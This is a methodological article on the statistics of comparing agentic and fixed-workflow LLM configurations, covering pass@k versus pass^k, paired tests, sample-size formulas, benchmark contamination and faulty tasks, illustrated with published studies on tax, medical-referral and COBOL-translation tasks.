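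They conclude that the choice of tools changes the cost of an answer but not whether it is right. The evidence on correctness is weaker than the evidence on cost, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Working back from the p-value for Claude Code on bug fixes gives a rough interval from 6 points worse to 3 points better. The agreement between runs is better evidence, since in every row at least 74% of the tasks had the same outcome in all nine runs across the three arms.

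A rank-based test can miss a difference in the mean. On bug fixes in the same study, Claude Code used 26% more input tokens with execute_code, but the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.75. A minority of tasks became much more expensive, one of them by $2.33, while 44 of the 100 tasks became cheaper. Yang and colleagues prefer the Wilcoxon test because a few pathological tasks dominate the average. But a developer who runs all 100 tasks pays for those too, so the mean difference is still the relevant figure for a budget.

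### A pilot on value-added tax

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) comes closer to comparing agentic and bounded configurations. The task is to determine how value-added tax applies to a cross-border sale. In one arm, a single agent chooses its own tool calls and produces the whole answer. In the other four, code sends five subtasks, such as finding the jurisdiction and looking up the rate, to one, two, three or five model-based workers in a fixed order. The workers can still call tools within their subtasks. All five arms share the same model, tools and validation checks. Each arm attempted 40 invented cases five times, and a rule engine supplied the correct answers.

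| Arm | Mean accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 66.5% to 84.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 62.5% to 81.0% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 75.0% to 91.0% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 74.5% to 91.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 68.5% to 85.5% |

Santos averaged the five repeats of each case, resampled cases for the intervals, and ran permutation tests on the paired differences. The published intervals imply that using the same cases for both arms reduced the standard error of the difference from about 6.5 points to about 3.7 for the single agent against one worker, but only from about 6.2 to about 5.1 for one worker against two. The second pair therefore had fewer hard cases in common than the first pair.

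Santos named four main comparisons before seeing any results and corrected for testing all four. The *Holm correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on. Two workers beat one by 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21 points and p = 0.043, which the correction raises to 0.172. None of the four comparisons was statistically significant after the correction.

Another of the four tested whether the fixed flow did better only because it used more tokens. Santos gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, and it reached 76.5%, 6.5 points behind the two-worker arm, with an interval from 16.5 behind to 2.5 ahead. Santos calls this inconclusive and estimates that a confirmatory study would need about 90 cases. All these tests compare mean accuracy, or pass@1, so they don't show which arm is more repeatable, even though five repeats per case would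 be enough to estimate pass^5.

### What counts as one trial

Pairing works only if a trial is defined the same way in both arms. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested models on 100 tasks in AgentScript, a language Salesforce uses to define customer service agents. In the direct arm, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one program per task without any tools. The benchmark ran that program three times and counted the task as solved if any run passed all the checks. The model scored 25% on this measure, which the paper calls pass@3. In the agentic arm, the same model could edit, compile and test its program for up to 50 turns, and it scored 33%, which the paper calls pass@1.

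Neither figure fits the definitions of pass@k used so far, where a trial is a complete attempt from a fresh start. In the direct arm, the model wrote one program, which was run three times. That captures the randomness of running the program but not of writing it. The agentic arm had many attempts and could run the same checks that decide the grade. The main text says that the final draft counted, but an appendix says in addition that the best program in the whole run counted. If the best one counted, the 33% is closer to a pass@k in which the grader picks the best attempt.

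The two scores also come without a count of the tasks both arms solved. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.008 if the agentic arm solved all 25 of the direct arm's tasks and 8 more, but about 0.36 if the arms solved no tasks in common. Publishing per-task results would let readers calculate the actual p-value.

Retries inside an agent's loop can inflate its pass@1. If an arm has a 0.5 chance of passing on each independent attempt and may try up to three times, stopping when the grader reports success, it will score 87.5%. That is the original arm's pass@3, reported as pass@1. Retries belong inside a trial if the signal that triggers them will exist in deployment, such as a compiler error or a rejected form. If the signal comes from the answer key, each retry is another trial, and the comparison should give the other arm the same number of trials.

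Santos let each arm retry in its own way and counted the tokens. The single agent could redo its whole answer up to three times after a validation failure, while the orchestrated arms redid single subtasks. A later experiment unintentionally suggested how much retries can matter. When Santos forced a worker to time out, the one-worker arm restarted the entire job and scored 88.0%, 16 points above its normal score, using nearly three times the tokens. That was the best of many exploratory results, so it may partly be luck.

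Both configurations also need the same rule for crashes and timeouts. Yang and colleagues exclude runs with a broken environment from the pass rate but count runs longer than 60 minutes as failures. Either choice can be reasonable, but an analyst who drops a task for one configuration also has to drop it for the other, or the pairs no longer match.

### What carries over between trials

If the flight database keeps the changes from the first trial, the agent in the second trial finds the customer already on the new flight. The trials are then no longer independent, and whichever configuration runs second has a different task.

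To give each arm a fresh start, Yang and colleagues' system discards every change and rebuilds the working copy of the code repository between arms, because the standard reset command doesn't delete new files that an earlier arm created. The system also removes the project's history, where an agent could find the official fix. The team could not control the AI companies' caches, which make repeated text cheaper, so they adjusted the costs to account for caching.

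One arm may also have been built or prompted with the test tasks. The maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because its prompt examples included test tasks, according to the leaderboard's changelog. A bounded arm can have a similar problem if its programmer reads the test tasks while writing the procedure. To avoid this, Santos tuned the single agent's prompt on eight separate cases.

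Errors in the test software can also affect only one arm. In the first run of Santos's pilot, the worker that computes the tax amount did not reliably receive the invoice lines, and the two-worker arm failed every case that needed an amount. Santos fixed the error, reran the whole main experiment and kept the discarded runs in the published files. If the error had gone unnoticed, its effect would have been mistaken for an effect of the design in the paired analysis.

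### Faulty tasks

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench and found answer keys that break the benchmark's rules. In one airline task, the key has the agent issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants to do neither. In a retail task, the key has the agent exchange an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids.

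Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* also gives a count of 24 faulty airline tasks. The phrase "26 tasks with grading/specification issues removed" in a link on that page refers to the 26 tasks that remain, as the page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* confirms. The best accuracy is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the 26 remaining tasks.

Tasks that neither configuration can pass shrink the measured gap between their pass rates. If one configuration leads by 20 percentage points on 26 tasks and both fail the other 24, its lead on all 50 is about 10 points. Those 24 tasks don't affect McNemar's test, which uses only tasks that one configuration passes and the other fails.

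Wrong answer keys distort the comparison more when they favour one arm. A bounded arm whose code enforces the certificate rule will fail the $150 task every time, while an agentic arm will pass it whenever the model breaks the rule. The benchmark then gives credit for the mistake that the bounded design prevents, and with enough such tasks the agentic arm could score higher on both pass@k and pass^k.

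Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and released a new version, τ-Bench Verified. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a software vendor's guide, the original repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date, and a 2026 successor includes more than 75 task fixes. An analyst who drops faulty tasks instead of correcting them should identify them from the instructions and the answer key, without knowing which arm passed them, since dropping tasks because a favoured arm failed them would bias the comparison.

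### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

The invented experiment above supports two opposite headlines:

| Measure | Bounded | Agentic | Exact or permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.0% | 67.6% | 0.004 |
| pass@5 | 58.0% | 76.0% | below 0.001 |
| pass^5 | 58.0% | 46.0% | 0.023 |

A developer who prefers agents could report only the first two rows, and one who prefers fixed flows could report only the third. All three differences are real in the invented data, so the mistake would be reporting only some of them. Testing several measures also makes a false positive more likely when the two configurations perform equally well. Three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 14% of the time. These measures overlap, so the rate is lower than 14% but still above 5%.

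Researchers should name one primary measure, its k and the direction of the expected effect before running anything, and report the other measures as secondary. Before looking at the results, Santos saved the analysis plan and three conditions for rejecting the pilot's hypotheses in version control, which timestamps them. One condition tested the hypothesis that an intermediate number of workers is best by requiring an intermediate arm to clearly beat both the one-worker and five-worker arms. The two-worker arm beat the five-worker arm by 6 points, but the interval ran from 0.5 behind to 12.5 ahead, so Santos reported the hypothesis as unsupported even though the averages pointed that way.

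Singh described the null result of the first DreamBench-SWE experiment as a failure to find a difference, not as proof that the two systems are equal. Before the follow-up, Singh set a new plan of six comparisons against an agent without memory. Some of the planned systems failed technical checks before the experiment began, so only three comparisons could go ahead. Singh assigned the missing three p = 1, which kept the correction for multiple comparisons as strict as planned, and the three that ran were still significant.

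## How many tasks and trials does it take to detect a difference?

Running more trials on the same 100 bookings gives a more precise comparison of the configurations on those 100. Finding out which would do better on next month's bookings requires testing them on more bookings.

The *power* of an experiment is the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out both for tests of language models by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool.

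### Why extra trials stop helping

Miller splits the variance of an average score into the same two parts as the ICC does, the between-task variance of p and the within-task average of p(1 − p). With N tasks and K trials of each:

variance of the score = (variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / K) / N

Extra trials shrink only the second part, and extra tasks shrink both. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of p is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

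Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variance between trials. Suppose each question is true or false, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer. Every question with p above 0.5 becomes a certain pass, and every other one a certain fail, so the variance of p triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one trial per question, the total variance at the original temperature was also 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so the developer gains no precision. With several trials per question, they lose precision. The average can also change. If p is instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the true score rises from 67% to 75%.

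### The sample-size formula

When both arms attempt the same tasks, the relevant quantity is the difference between their success probabilities on each task. Let ω be the standard deviation of that difference across tasks, vA and vB each arm's average p(1 − p), K the number of trials per arm, and Δ the gap to detect. For a paired test at the 5% level with 80% power, Miller's formula gives the number of tasks:

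N = 7.85 × (ω² + (vA + vB)/K) / Δ²

The constant, 7.85, is approximately the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

Take ω = 0.25 and vA + vB = 0.24, so each arm's average p(1 − p) is 0.12, about half the maximum of 0.25. To detect a gap of 5 points:

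| Trials per arm (K) | Tasks (N) | Total trials, both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 448 | 2,688 |
| 5 | 347 | 3,470 |
| 10 | 272 | 5,440 |
| Unlimited | 197 | – |

A developer with fewer than 197 tasks can't reliably detect this gap on new tasks, whatever the budget for trials. One trial per task needs the fewest trials in total, which holds for any values in the formula. But it gives no information about repeatability, and someone has to write and check 950 tasks. If a new task costs as much as c trials, the total cost is lowest at about

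K = √(c × (vA + vB) / (2ω²))

With the values above, that is about 3 trials if a task costs as much as 5 trials, and about 6 if it costs as much as 20.

In Miller's more optimistic worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap. The example assumes that scores don't vary between trials, which a researcher can ensure by reading the probability of the right answer directly from the model. That isn't possible for an agent that takes thirty steps. If each question gets one sampled answer and p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

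N also counts independent tasks. One of Miller's tests, MGSM, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the overlap between translations raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

### Estimating ω from a pilot

The spread of observed differences between the arms is larger than ω because it also includes the variation between trials. A pilot with at least two trials per task can separate the two sources of variation. For each arm, v is the average across tasks of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1), where p̂ is a task's observed pass rate and K is the number of trials per task in each arm. Then ω² is the variance of the observed differences minus (vA + vB)/K.

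In the previous section's invented experiment, with 100 tasks and five trials, the observed per-task differences had a variance of 0.102. The bounded arm never varied between trials, so its v is 0, and the agentic arm's is 0.072. That gives ω² = 0.102 − 0.072/5 = 0.088, or ω of about 0.30. The minimum detectable effect was 9.0 points, slightly less than the observed difference of 9.6 points.

The confidence intervals in Santos's tax pilot imply that ω² + (vA + vB)/K was about 0.10 for two workers against one and 0.05 for one worker against the single agent. The example above, also with five trials, gives 0.11. At 0.10, detecting the 11-point gap between one worker and two takes about 68 cases, or about 95 after correcting for four comparisons, which is close to Santos's estimate.

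Comparing an agentic arm with a bounded arm may take more tasks than comparing two similar agents, because the two arms may have fewer hard tasks in common. In the earlier constructed example, the agentic arm led by 5.6 points on pass@1. ω is smallest when the procedure covers exactly the requests on which the agentic arm succeeds most often, and even then it is 0.35. With that ω, detecting the 5.6-point lead takes about 700 tasks with one trial each, or about 390 with five.

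### Nine runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many times a researcher should run the whole of SWE-bench Verified to detect an improvement. The number of runs per arm is 2 × 7.85 × (spread / improvement)², where the spread is the standard deviation of the total score between runs. The table uses the smallest, median and largest spreads that they measured:

| Improvement | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
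|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median spread, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per arm, or 9,000 trials across both arms. This assumes the spread is known in advance. If the test has to estimate the spread from the same runs, it needs about one more run per arm.

These figures hold the 500 tasks fixed and contain no ω, so they apply to which arm is better on these tasks. The same experiment is less sensitive to a difference on new coding tasks. A spread of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a v of about 0.11 for each arm. With ω = 0.25, the minimum detectable effect for new tasks is then 3.7 points with nine runs per arm and 3.3 points with 36. The additional 27,000 trials would let a researcher detect a 1-point difference on SWE-bench Verified but would barely improve their ability to detect a difference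 on other software projects.

The fixed set of tasks may be the right target for a team that reruns its own test suite before every release, but it's the wrong one for a claim that agents beat fixed workflows at fixing bugs, because that claim also covers bugs outside the set.

### Eighty-four tasks, sixteen attempts each

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports what differences a real suite can detect. The study tested 13 models on 84 tasks in Roblox Studio, the editor for building Roblox games. A typical task is to add a new feature to an existing game. Automatic checks, many of them run in a simulated play session, inspect the result. Each model attempted each task 16 times, for a total of 17,472 attempts. All 13 models ran as agents in the same harness, so the study compares models, not agentic and bounded designs.

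Across the 78 pairs of models, the median minimum detectable effect was 9.2 points, with a range of 6.2 to 11.7. Without pairing, the median would be 18.3 points, so pairing helped about as much as quadrupling the number of tasks. The paired analysis detected a difference in 34 of the 78 pairs, and 15 of those remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

The minimum detectable effect of 9.2 points implies that ω for the median pair is between about 0.24 and 0.30. Sixteen attempts per task had therefore removed most of the variation that repetition can remove. Even with unlimited attempts, this pair's minimum detectable effect would be at least 7.4 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 285 tasks with 16 attempts each.

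The two leading models show why ω is so large. Claude Fable 5 passed 51.7% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash 51.6%, yet their success rates differed significantly on 17 tasks. Eight favoured one model and nine the other. Two identical models would differ by chance on fewer than one task, on average. With 16 attempts, a developer can therefore tell which of the two is better at a particular kind of feature, such as one that changes the scene, but not which is better overall.

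For the same pair, Gemini leads on pass@5, by 66.7% to 63.7%, and Claude leads on pass^5, by 39.4% to 34.5%. With 84 tasks, gaps of 3 and 5 points could arise by chance, so the averages alone don't establish a real trade-off between best-case and repeat success.

### A baseline that moved by itself

Running one configuration against itself directly tests how much of a gap could be noise. Nguyen (2026) did this in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, using Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, to fix issues in Python projects. AI agents wrote the evaluation code, the analyses and the text, and other AI agents checked them, but Nguyen released the result of every run.

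When the unchanged agent attempted the same 128 tasks again, its score changed by 1.17 points. Over eight runs, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so the other 35 produced all the variation. If neither arm in a comparison can solve those 83 tasks, the difference on each is zero, and the experiment has roughly the power of one with 45 tasks. A much stronger arm might solve some of them, so a developer should keep them in the suite but plan for the possibility that they won't help detect a difference.

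Nguyen also tested whether gains held up on new tasks. Three modified versions of the agent beat the baseline by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points on a set of 48 tasks. Nguyen then compared each version with the baseline once, on tasks that had not been used to choose it and under a rule written beforehand. The differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none of the versions passed. The third had a one-sided p-value of 0.04, but the rule required 0.025. Some shrinkage should be expected, because each version was chosen as the best of several variants, and that selection favors variants that scored well partly by luck.

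Before using the rule, Nguyen simulated how often it would accept a real improvement. If the improvement was about 5 points and spread evenly over all tasks, the rule accepted it about 60% of the time with 72 tasks and 90% of the time with 200. If the gain came from only four of the software projects, the rule accepted it 16% of the time with 72 tasks and 25% with 200. These rates are lower partly because the rule requires gains in several projects, and partly because a concentrated gain makes ω larger. This matters for bounded designs because they tend to help only on the kinds of task the programmer had in mind.

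### When the configuration itself is a random draw

Sometimes an automatic process produces one of the configurations being compared. In agent evolution, a language model proposes changes to an agent's prompts, stored skills or code, and the process usually keeps the versions that score higher. Running the process twice gives two different agents. A comparison between two such methods therefore has two sources of variation: σ, the noise in scoring any one agent, and τ, the spread in true quality among the agents that one method produces.

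Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both quantities for seven methods and six models across 1,030 independent evolution runs. They also surveyed 171 results in nine papers and found that the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, with quartiles of 1.2 and 6.6. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one evolution run. The table shows how many independent evolution runs per method are needed to detect gaps of those sizes if each resulting agent is scored once.

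| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA (questions on Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Comparing four methods on Terminal-Bench with one run each identified the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Scoring each agent many times would reduce the number of runs needed to detect a 3.4-point gap from 23 to about 3, because most of the variation on Terminal-Bench is scoring noise. On ALFWorld, where the agents themselves differ more, the number of runs needed would fall only from 19 to about 9.

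As with SWE-bench, these figures hold the test tasks fixed, and the Terminal-Bench test set had only 53 tasks. The figures are also relevant to bounded designs. If a model generates the workflow, or an optimizer tunes its prompts, testing one version does not measure how well the approach works in general. The same is presumably true of a handwritten workflow, since another programmer would have written a different one, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

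### Stopping early

Since trials are expensive, a developer may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once one arm is clearly ahead. Without a correction, this raises the false positive rate. If the arms are equally good and the developer tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, at least one test will be significant about 14% of the time. The developer can correct for this by scheduling the five tests in advance and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each.

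Automatic tuning makes the problem worse because it compares scores in every round and keeps whatever looks better. Zeng and colleagues followed two evolution methods round by round. The agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points by the methods' own scores, but the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points when the researchers rescored every version with eight attempts per task.

An *anytime-valid* test stays valid however often a developer checks the results. Zeng and colleagues cite PACE, a method that uses such a test to decide whether a self-modifying agent should accept a change. Suppose a developer has paired pass-or-fail results and wants to know whether the bounded arm passes all five trials of a task more often than the agentic arm. In a simple version of the test, the developer starts with 1 and updates it after each task on which only one arm passes all five trials, multiplying by 1.4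 if that is the bounded arm and by 0.6 if it is the agentic arm. If the arms are equally good, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, regardless of how often the developer checks. The tasks have to arrive in random order, and the developer has to choose the multipliers beforehand.

Nine straight disagreements in favour of the bounded arm would end the test. The 18 to 6 split in the previous section gives 1.4¹⁸ × 0.6⁶ = 19.9, just short of the 20 needed to stop, so the test would have ended only if the product had reached 20 earlier. The exact test on the same data gave a clearly significant result. A developer who wants to be able to stop at any time therefore gets somewhat weaker evidence from the same tasks, but saves many trials when the gap is large.

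### How many trials does pass^k need?

Any unbiased estimator of pass^k needs at least k trials per task. With n trials, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial of degree at most n in p, the task's success probability. If n is less than k, that polynomial can't equal p^k for every value of p, because p^k has degree k.

The two arms constructed earlier with different mixes of p had the same pass@1 (50%) and pass^2 (29%), but their pass^3 was 19.7% and 17.3%. With two trials per task, both arms have the same probabilities of two, one and no passes, so no number of tasks would reveal the difference in pass^3.

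Running more than k trials greatly reduces the variance of each task's pass^k estimate. For a task with p = 0.9, pass^5 is 0.59, and the variance of its unbiased estimate falls from 0.24 with five trials to about 0.05 with 20.

A perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a task passes n times out of n, the 95% lower bound on its pass rate p is 0.05^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce that record less than 5% of the time. The bound on pass^8 is then 0.05^(8/n).

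| Passes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as | Pass^8 could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.30 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| 228 | 1.3% | 0.90 |

An airline would need 228 passes without a failure to be confident that it has at least a 90% chance of handling one particular request correctly eight times in a row.

Results from the rest of a suite can narrow this uncertainty. In the Thinkingbox tests, Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of 507 tasks in all 20 trials, and passed some trials and failed others on 160. A task with a failure rate of 13.9% would pass all 20 trials only one time in twenty. For every such task among the 241, there should be about 19 among the 160 mixed ones, so probably no more than about eight of the 241 are that unreliable. The share of tasks passed in all 20 trials, 47.5%, has a standard error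 of 2.2 points as an estimate for new tasks of the same kind.

Comparing two arms on pass^k often takes more tasks than comparing them on pass@1. With exactly k trials, each task contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the difference. If the arms disagree on a share D of the tasks:

N = 7.85 × (D − Δ²) / Δ²

In the previous section's experiment, D was 0.24. At that rate, detecting a 5-point gap in pass^5 takes 746 tasks with five trials each. Detecting a 5-point gap in pass@1 with the same data would take about 320 tasks.

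That comparison assumes equal gaps, but the gaps in a reversal may be unequal. In the constructed example with the 5.6-point lead on pass@1, the bounded arm led by 22.6 points on pass^5 and the agentic arm led by 29 points on pass@5. With five trials per task, detecting the 22.6-point gap would take about 40 tasks and detecting the 29-point gap about 20, again assuming that the procedure covers the easiest requests. A developer could therefore confirm that the measures disagree with much less data than it would take to find out which arm wins on a single attempt.

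Claiming a reversal requires detecting two differences in opposite directions. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each, and the two chances are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising that to 80% takes about 31% more tasks than the larger of the two sample sizes calculated for detecting each difference separately with 80% probability.

### From a gap to a design

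The table gives designs for a paired comparison at the 5% level with 80% power. The columns for pass@1 use ω = 0.25 and vA + vB = 0.24, and the column for pass^5 assumes that the arms disagree on 24% of tasks. Estimates from a pilot should replace these values wherever possible. The last column gives the number of trials of each task per arm for a developer who cares only about the 100 tasks at hand. The formulas use a normal approximation, so a suite of fewer than about 30 tasks is risky even where the table lists one.

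| Gap sought | Pass@1: new tasks, 1 trial | Pass@1: new tasks, 5 trials | Pass^5: new tasks, 5 trials | Pass@1: trials on a fixed set of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 | 22 | 40 | 1 |
| 10 points | 238 | 87 | 181 | 2 |
| 5 points | 950 | 347 | 746 | 8 |
| 3 points | 2,639 | 964 | 2,086 | 21 |
| 2 points | 5,936 | 2,169 | 4,702 | 48 |

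## What have direct comparisons of agentic and bounded configurations found?

The hypothesis predicts that an agentic configuration will score higher than a bounded one on pass@k but lower on pass^k. Testing this requires running both configurations on the same model, because a change of model alone can reverse a ranking, and attempting each task several times. Few direct comparisons have done both. Some omit one of the two measures but report enough other figures to limit its possible values.

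### One medical procedure, as text and as code

The clearest repeated-trial result comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested their own system, ARTIC, which compiles written procedures into code. The procedure in the test describes how to assign a referred patient to a care program. In the agentic arm, the model reads the whole procedure, fetches the patient's data and decides. In the bounded arm, a Python script controls the order of eight steps. A language model still does the work within a step, but it receives only the inputs that the step declares, and the script checks the result before moving on.

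One rule in the procedure shows why compiling it might help. A patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or have recently needed acute care. An agent reading the text may mistake the "or" for an "and", or it may follow the referring doctor's request for a different program and overlook a recent hospital stay. In the compiled version, the "or" is written into the code, and the step that decides on complex care never receives the doctor's message.

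Each arm attempted the same 25 simulated cases ten times:

| Arm | pass@1 | pass^10 | Cases passed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure as text (agentic) | about 51% | 16% | 4 |
| Compiled procedure (bounded) | about 88% | 72% | 18 |

The bounded, compiled arm led on both measures, so the ranking did not reverse between one attempt and ten. The gap in pass^10 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the compiled arm failed at least once on each of the four cases that the text arm passed all ten times, the exact McNemar's test gives p = 0.004. With this much disagreement between the arms, 25 cases are enough to reliably detect a gap of roughly 37 to 46 points, and the observed gap was 56 points.

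Xu and colleagues do not report pass@10, but their other figures give a range for it. The compiled arm passed about 220 of its 250 runs, and 180 of those passes came from its 18 perfect cases. The other seven cases account for the remaining 40 or so passes, with at most nine each, so at least five of them passed at least once. The compiled arm's pass@10 is therefore at least 92%. By the same reasoning, the text arm's is between 56% and 100%, so the agentic arm could have the higher pass@10, but by two cases at most.

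The compiled arm differs from the text arm in more than who controls the steps. It can also repeat a step whose output fails a check, and it splits the work among several agents, which cut the average input per agent by 63% across three models. The checks don't use the answer key, so the retries count as part of a single trial. But the result still measures the combined effect of these differences, not the effect of step control alone.

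Xu and colleagues also tested other versions of the procedure on the same 25 cases. The table shows the success rates with one small model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

| Configuration | What sets the order of steps | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Model | 48% |
| Text rewritten into clearer instructions | Model | 72% |
| Python program written by a coding agent | Code | 12% |
| Workflow generated by MASFactory | Code | 0% |
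| Workflow generated by Chat2Workflow | Code | 52% |
| ARTIC without its optimization stage | Code | 48% |
| ARTIC without optimization or either kind of checking | Code | 0% |
| Full ARTIC | Code | 88% |

The optimization stage finds steps that give one agent too much to read or too many conditions to apply, and splits them. Without this stage, the compiled procedure did no better than the original text. The bounded versions ranged from 0% to 88%, so putting the order of steps into code was not enough to help. Most of the difference came from how well a person or program divided the work.

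Rewriting the text raised the agentic arm's result by 24 points. This agrees with the computer-use experiments described earlier, in which clearer instructions raised pass^3. But the ten-run comparison used the original text, so its 56-point gap is against the weaker of the two agentic arms, and the rewritten text might have narrowed the gap.

The compiled procedure is also one of several workflows that compiling could have produced. When three different models did the compiling, their workflows solved 76%, 80% and 84% of the cases, one to three cases fewer than the workflow in the main result, which solved 88%.

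Ten other domains, mostly standard industrial procedures, bring the total to 488 cases. Across the 11 domains and three models, the compiled version had the higher success rate in 29 of 33 combinations and tied in one. The text did better in the other three, all in warehouse inspection, where the compiled version scored exactly 50% with every model and the text scored 52%, 58% and 80%.

A fixed procedure that always succeeded on half the cases and always failed on the rest would also score 50% every time. If the compiled version behaved this way, and the 80% arm had a 0.8 chance of success on every case, the compiled version would score higher than the 80% arm on pass^k from k = 4, since 0.8⁴ is 41%. Warehouse inspection is therefore a good place to look for the predicted trade-off, but Xu and colleagues measured repeated success only in the medical domain.

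### COBOL translation with and without a fixed order

Lwin and Kumar kept their two configurations more alike, changing only whether the model or code controlled the order of steps, the retries and the stopping point. Both translated programs from a standard 382-program COBOL suite into Python, with each of three models.

Their success rate is pass@1, the share of runs in which the translated program finishes without errors and passes all its tests, averaged over programs. They also measured accuracy, the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. They used each program's 5th-percentile accuracy, the level below which only its worst 5% of runs fall, to describe the bad runs.

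| Model | Success rate: fixed order | Success rate: model in control | 5th-percentile accuracy: fixed order | 5th-percentile accuracy: model in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

The agentic arm produced a fully working program more often than the fixed order with all three models, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The fixed order had higher 5th-percentile accuracy with all three, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and slightly higher mean accuracy. These results are compatible because a failed run can miss anywhere from one test to all of them. With Claude, the figures imply that a failed run missed about 35% of its tests under the fixed order and 44% in the agentic arm.

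Of the results here, this one looks most like the hypothesis, but neither of its measures is the one needed to test it. The agentic arm leads on a single attempt, not on the best of several. The bounded arm leads on a graded score, which doesn't show that it passes all its runs more often. Because pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice pass@1, the agentic arm's leads on the two must add up to between 3.2 and 6.8 points, depending on the model. The bounded arm could win on pass^2 only if it lost on pass@2 by more than that total. We can't tell from the published figures whether it did.

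The evidence that the fixed order varies less between runs is also weak. One sign of variation is the gap between an arm's mean accuracy and its 5th percentile. With Claude, the gap was 0.7 points under the fixed order and 0.8 with the model in control. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 0.7 and 0.6, so the agentic arm was slightly steadier. Only Grok showed a clear difference, with a gap of 1.0 under the fixed order and 1.7 with the model in control.

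Lwin and Kumar do not state how many times they ran each program, and they give no confidence intervals or significance tests. With ω = 0.25, the value used in the earlier sample-size tables, the smallest difference in success rate that 382 programs could reliably detect is about 3.6 points, even with unlimited runs. With ω = 0.1, it is 1.4 points. Two arms that both pass about 90% of the time probably have a fairly small ω, and the direction was the same for all three models, so the agentic lead in success rate may well be real. The differences in 5th-percentile accuracy are harder to judge.

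There is also reason to doubt the scoring. In the suite's own test harness, the fixed-order translations passed 9,006 checks and the agentic ones passed 8,986, but the original COBOL programs passed only 8,886. A faithful translation should fail the checks that the original fails. The two arms differed by only 20 checks, while each passed at least 100 more than the programs they were supposed to reproduce.

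### Less variation in a graded score

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also report a repeated-run result in *FLOWSCOUT*. Their system generates workflows automatically from records of past tasks. It finds the most common pattern of tool calls in the records, turns it into a graph of model and tool calls, and edits the graph to improve its results on past queries. The finished graph sets the order of steps, but the model still chooses a specific tool and its arguments at each tool step, so the bounded arm is freer than the fixed pipelines above.

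On tasks in finance, sports, travel and weather, the workflows' coefficient of variation across repeated runs was 62% lower than that of ReAct, a standard agent loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. It was 28% lower than that of AFlow, an earlier method that also generates workflows but uses model calls in place of real tools. These figures imply that AFlow's variation was roughly half of ReAct's, so both workflow methods varied less than the agent loop.

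A higher average score lowers the coefficient of variation even if runs vary as much as before. The new workflows' average was at least 17.7% higher than any baseline's on the final result and at least 92.7% higher on choosing the right tools. A 62% lower coefficient therefore means the standard deviation fell by at most 55% for the final result or 27% for tool choice.

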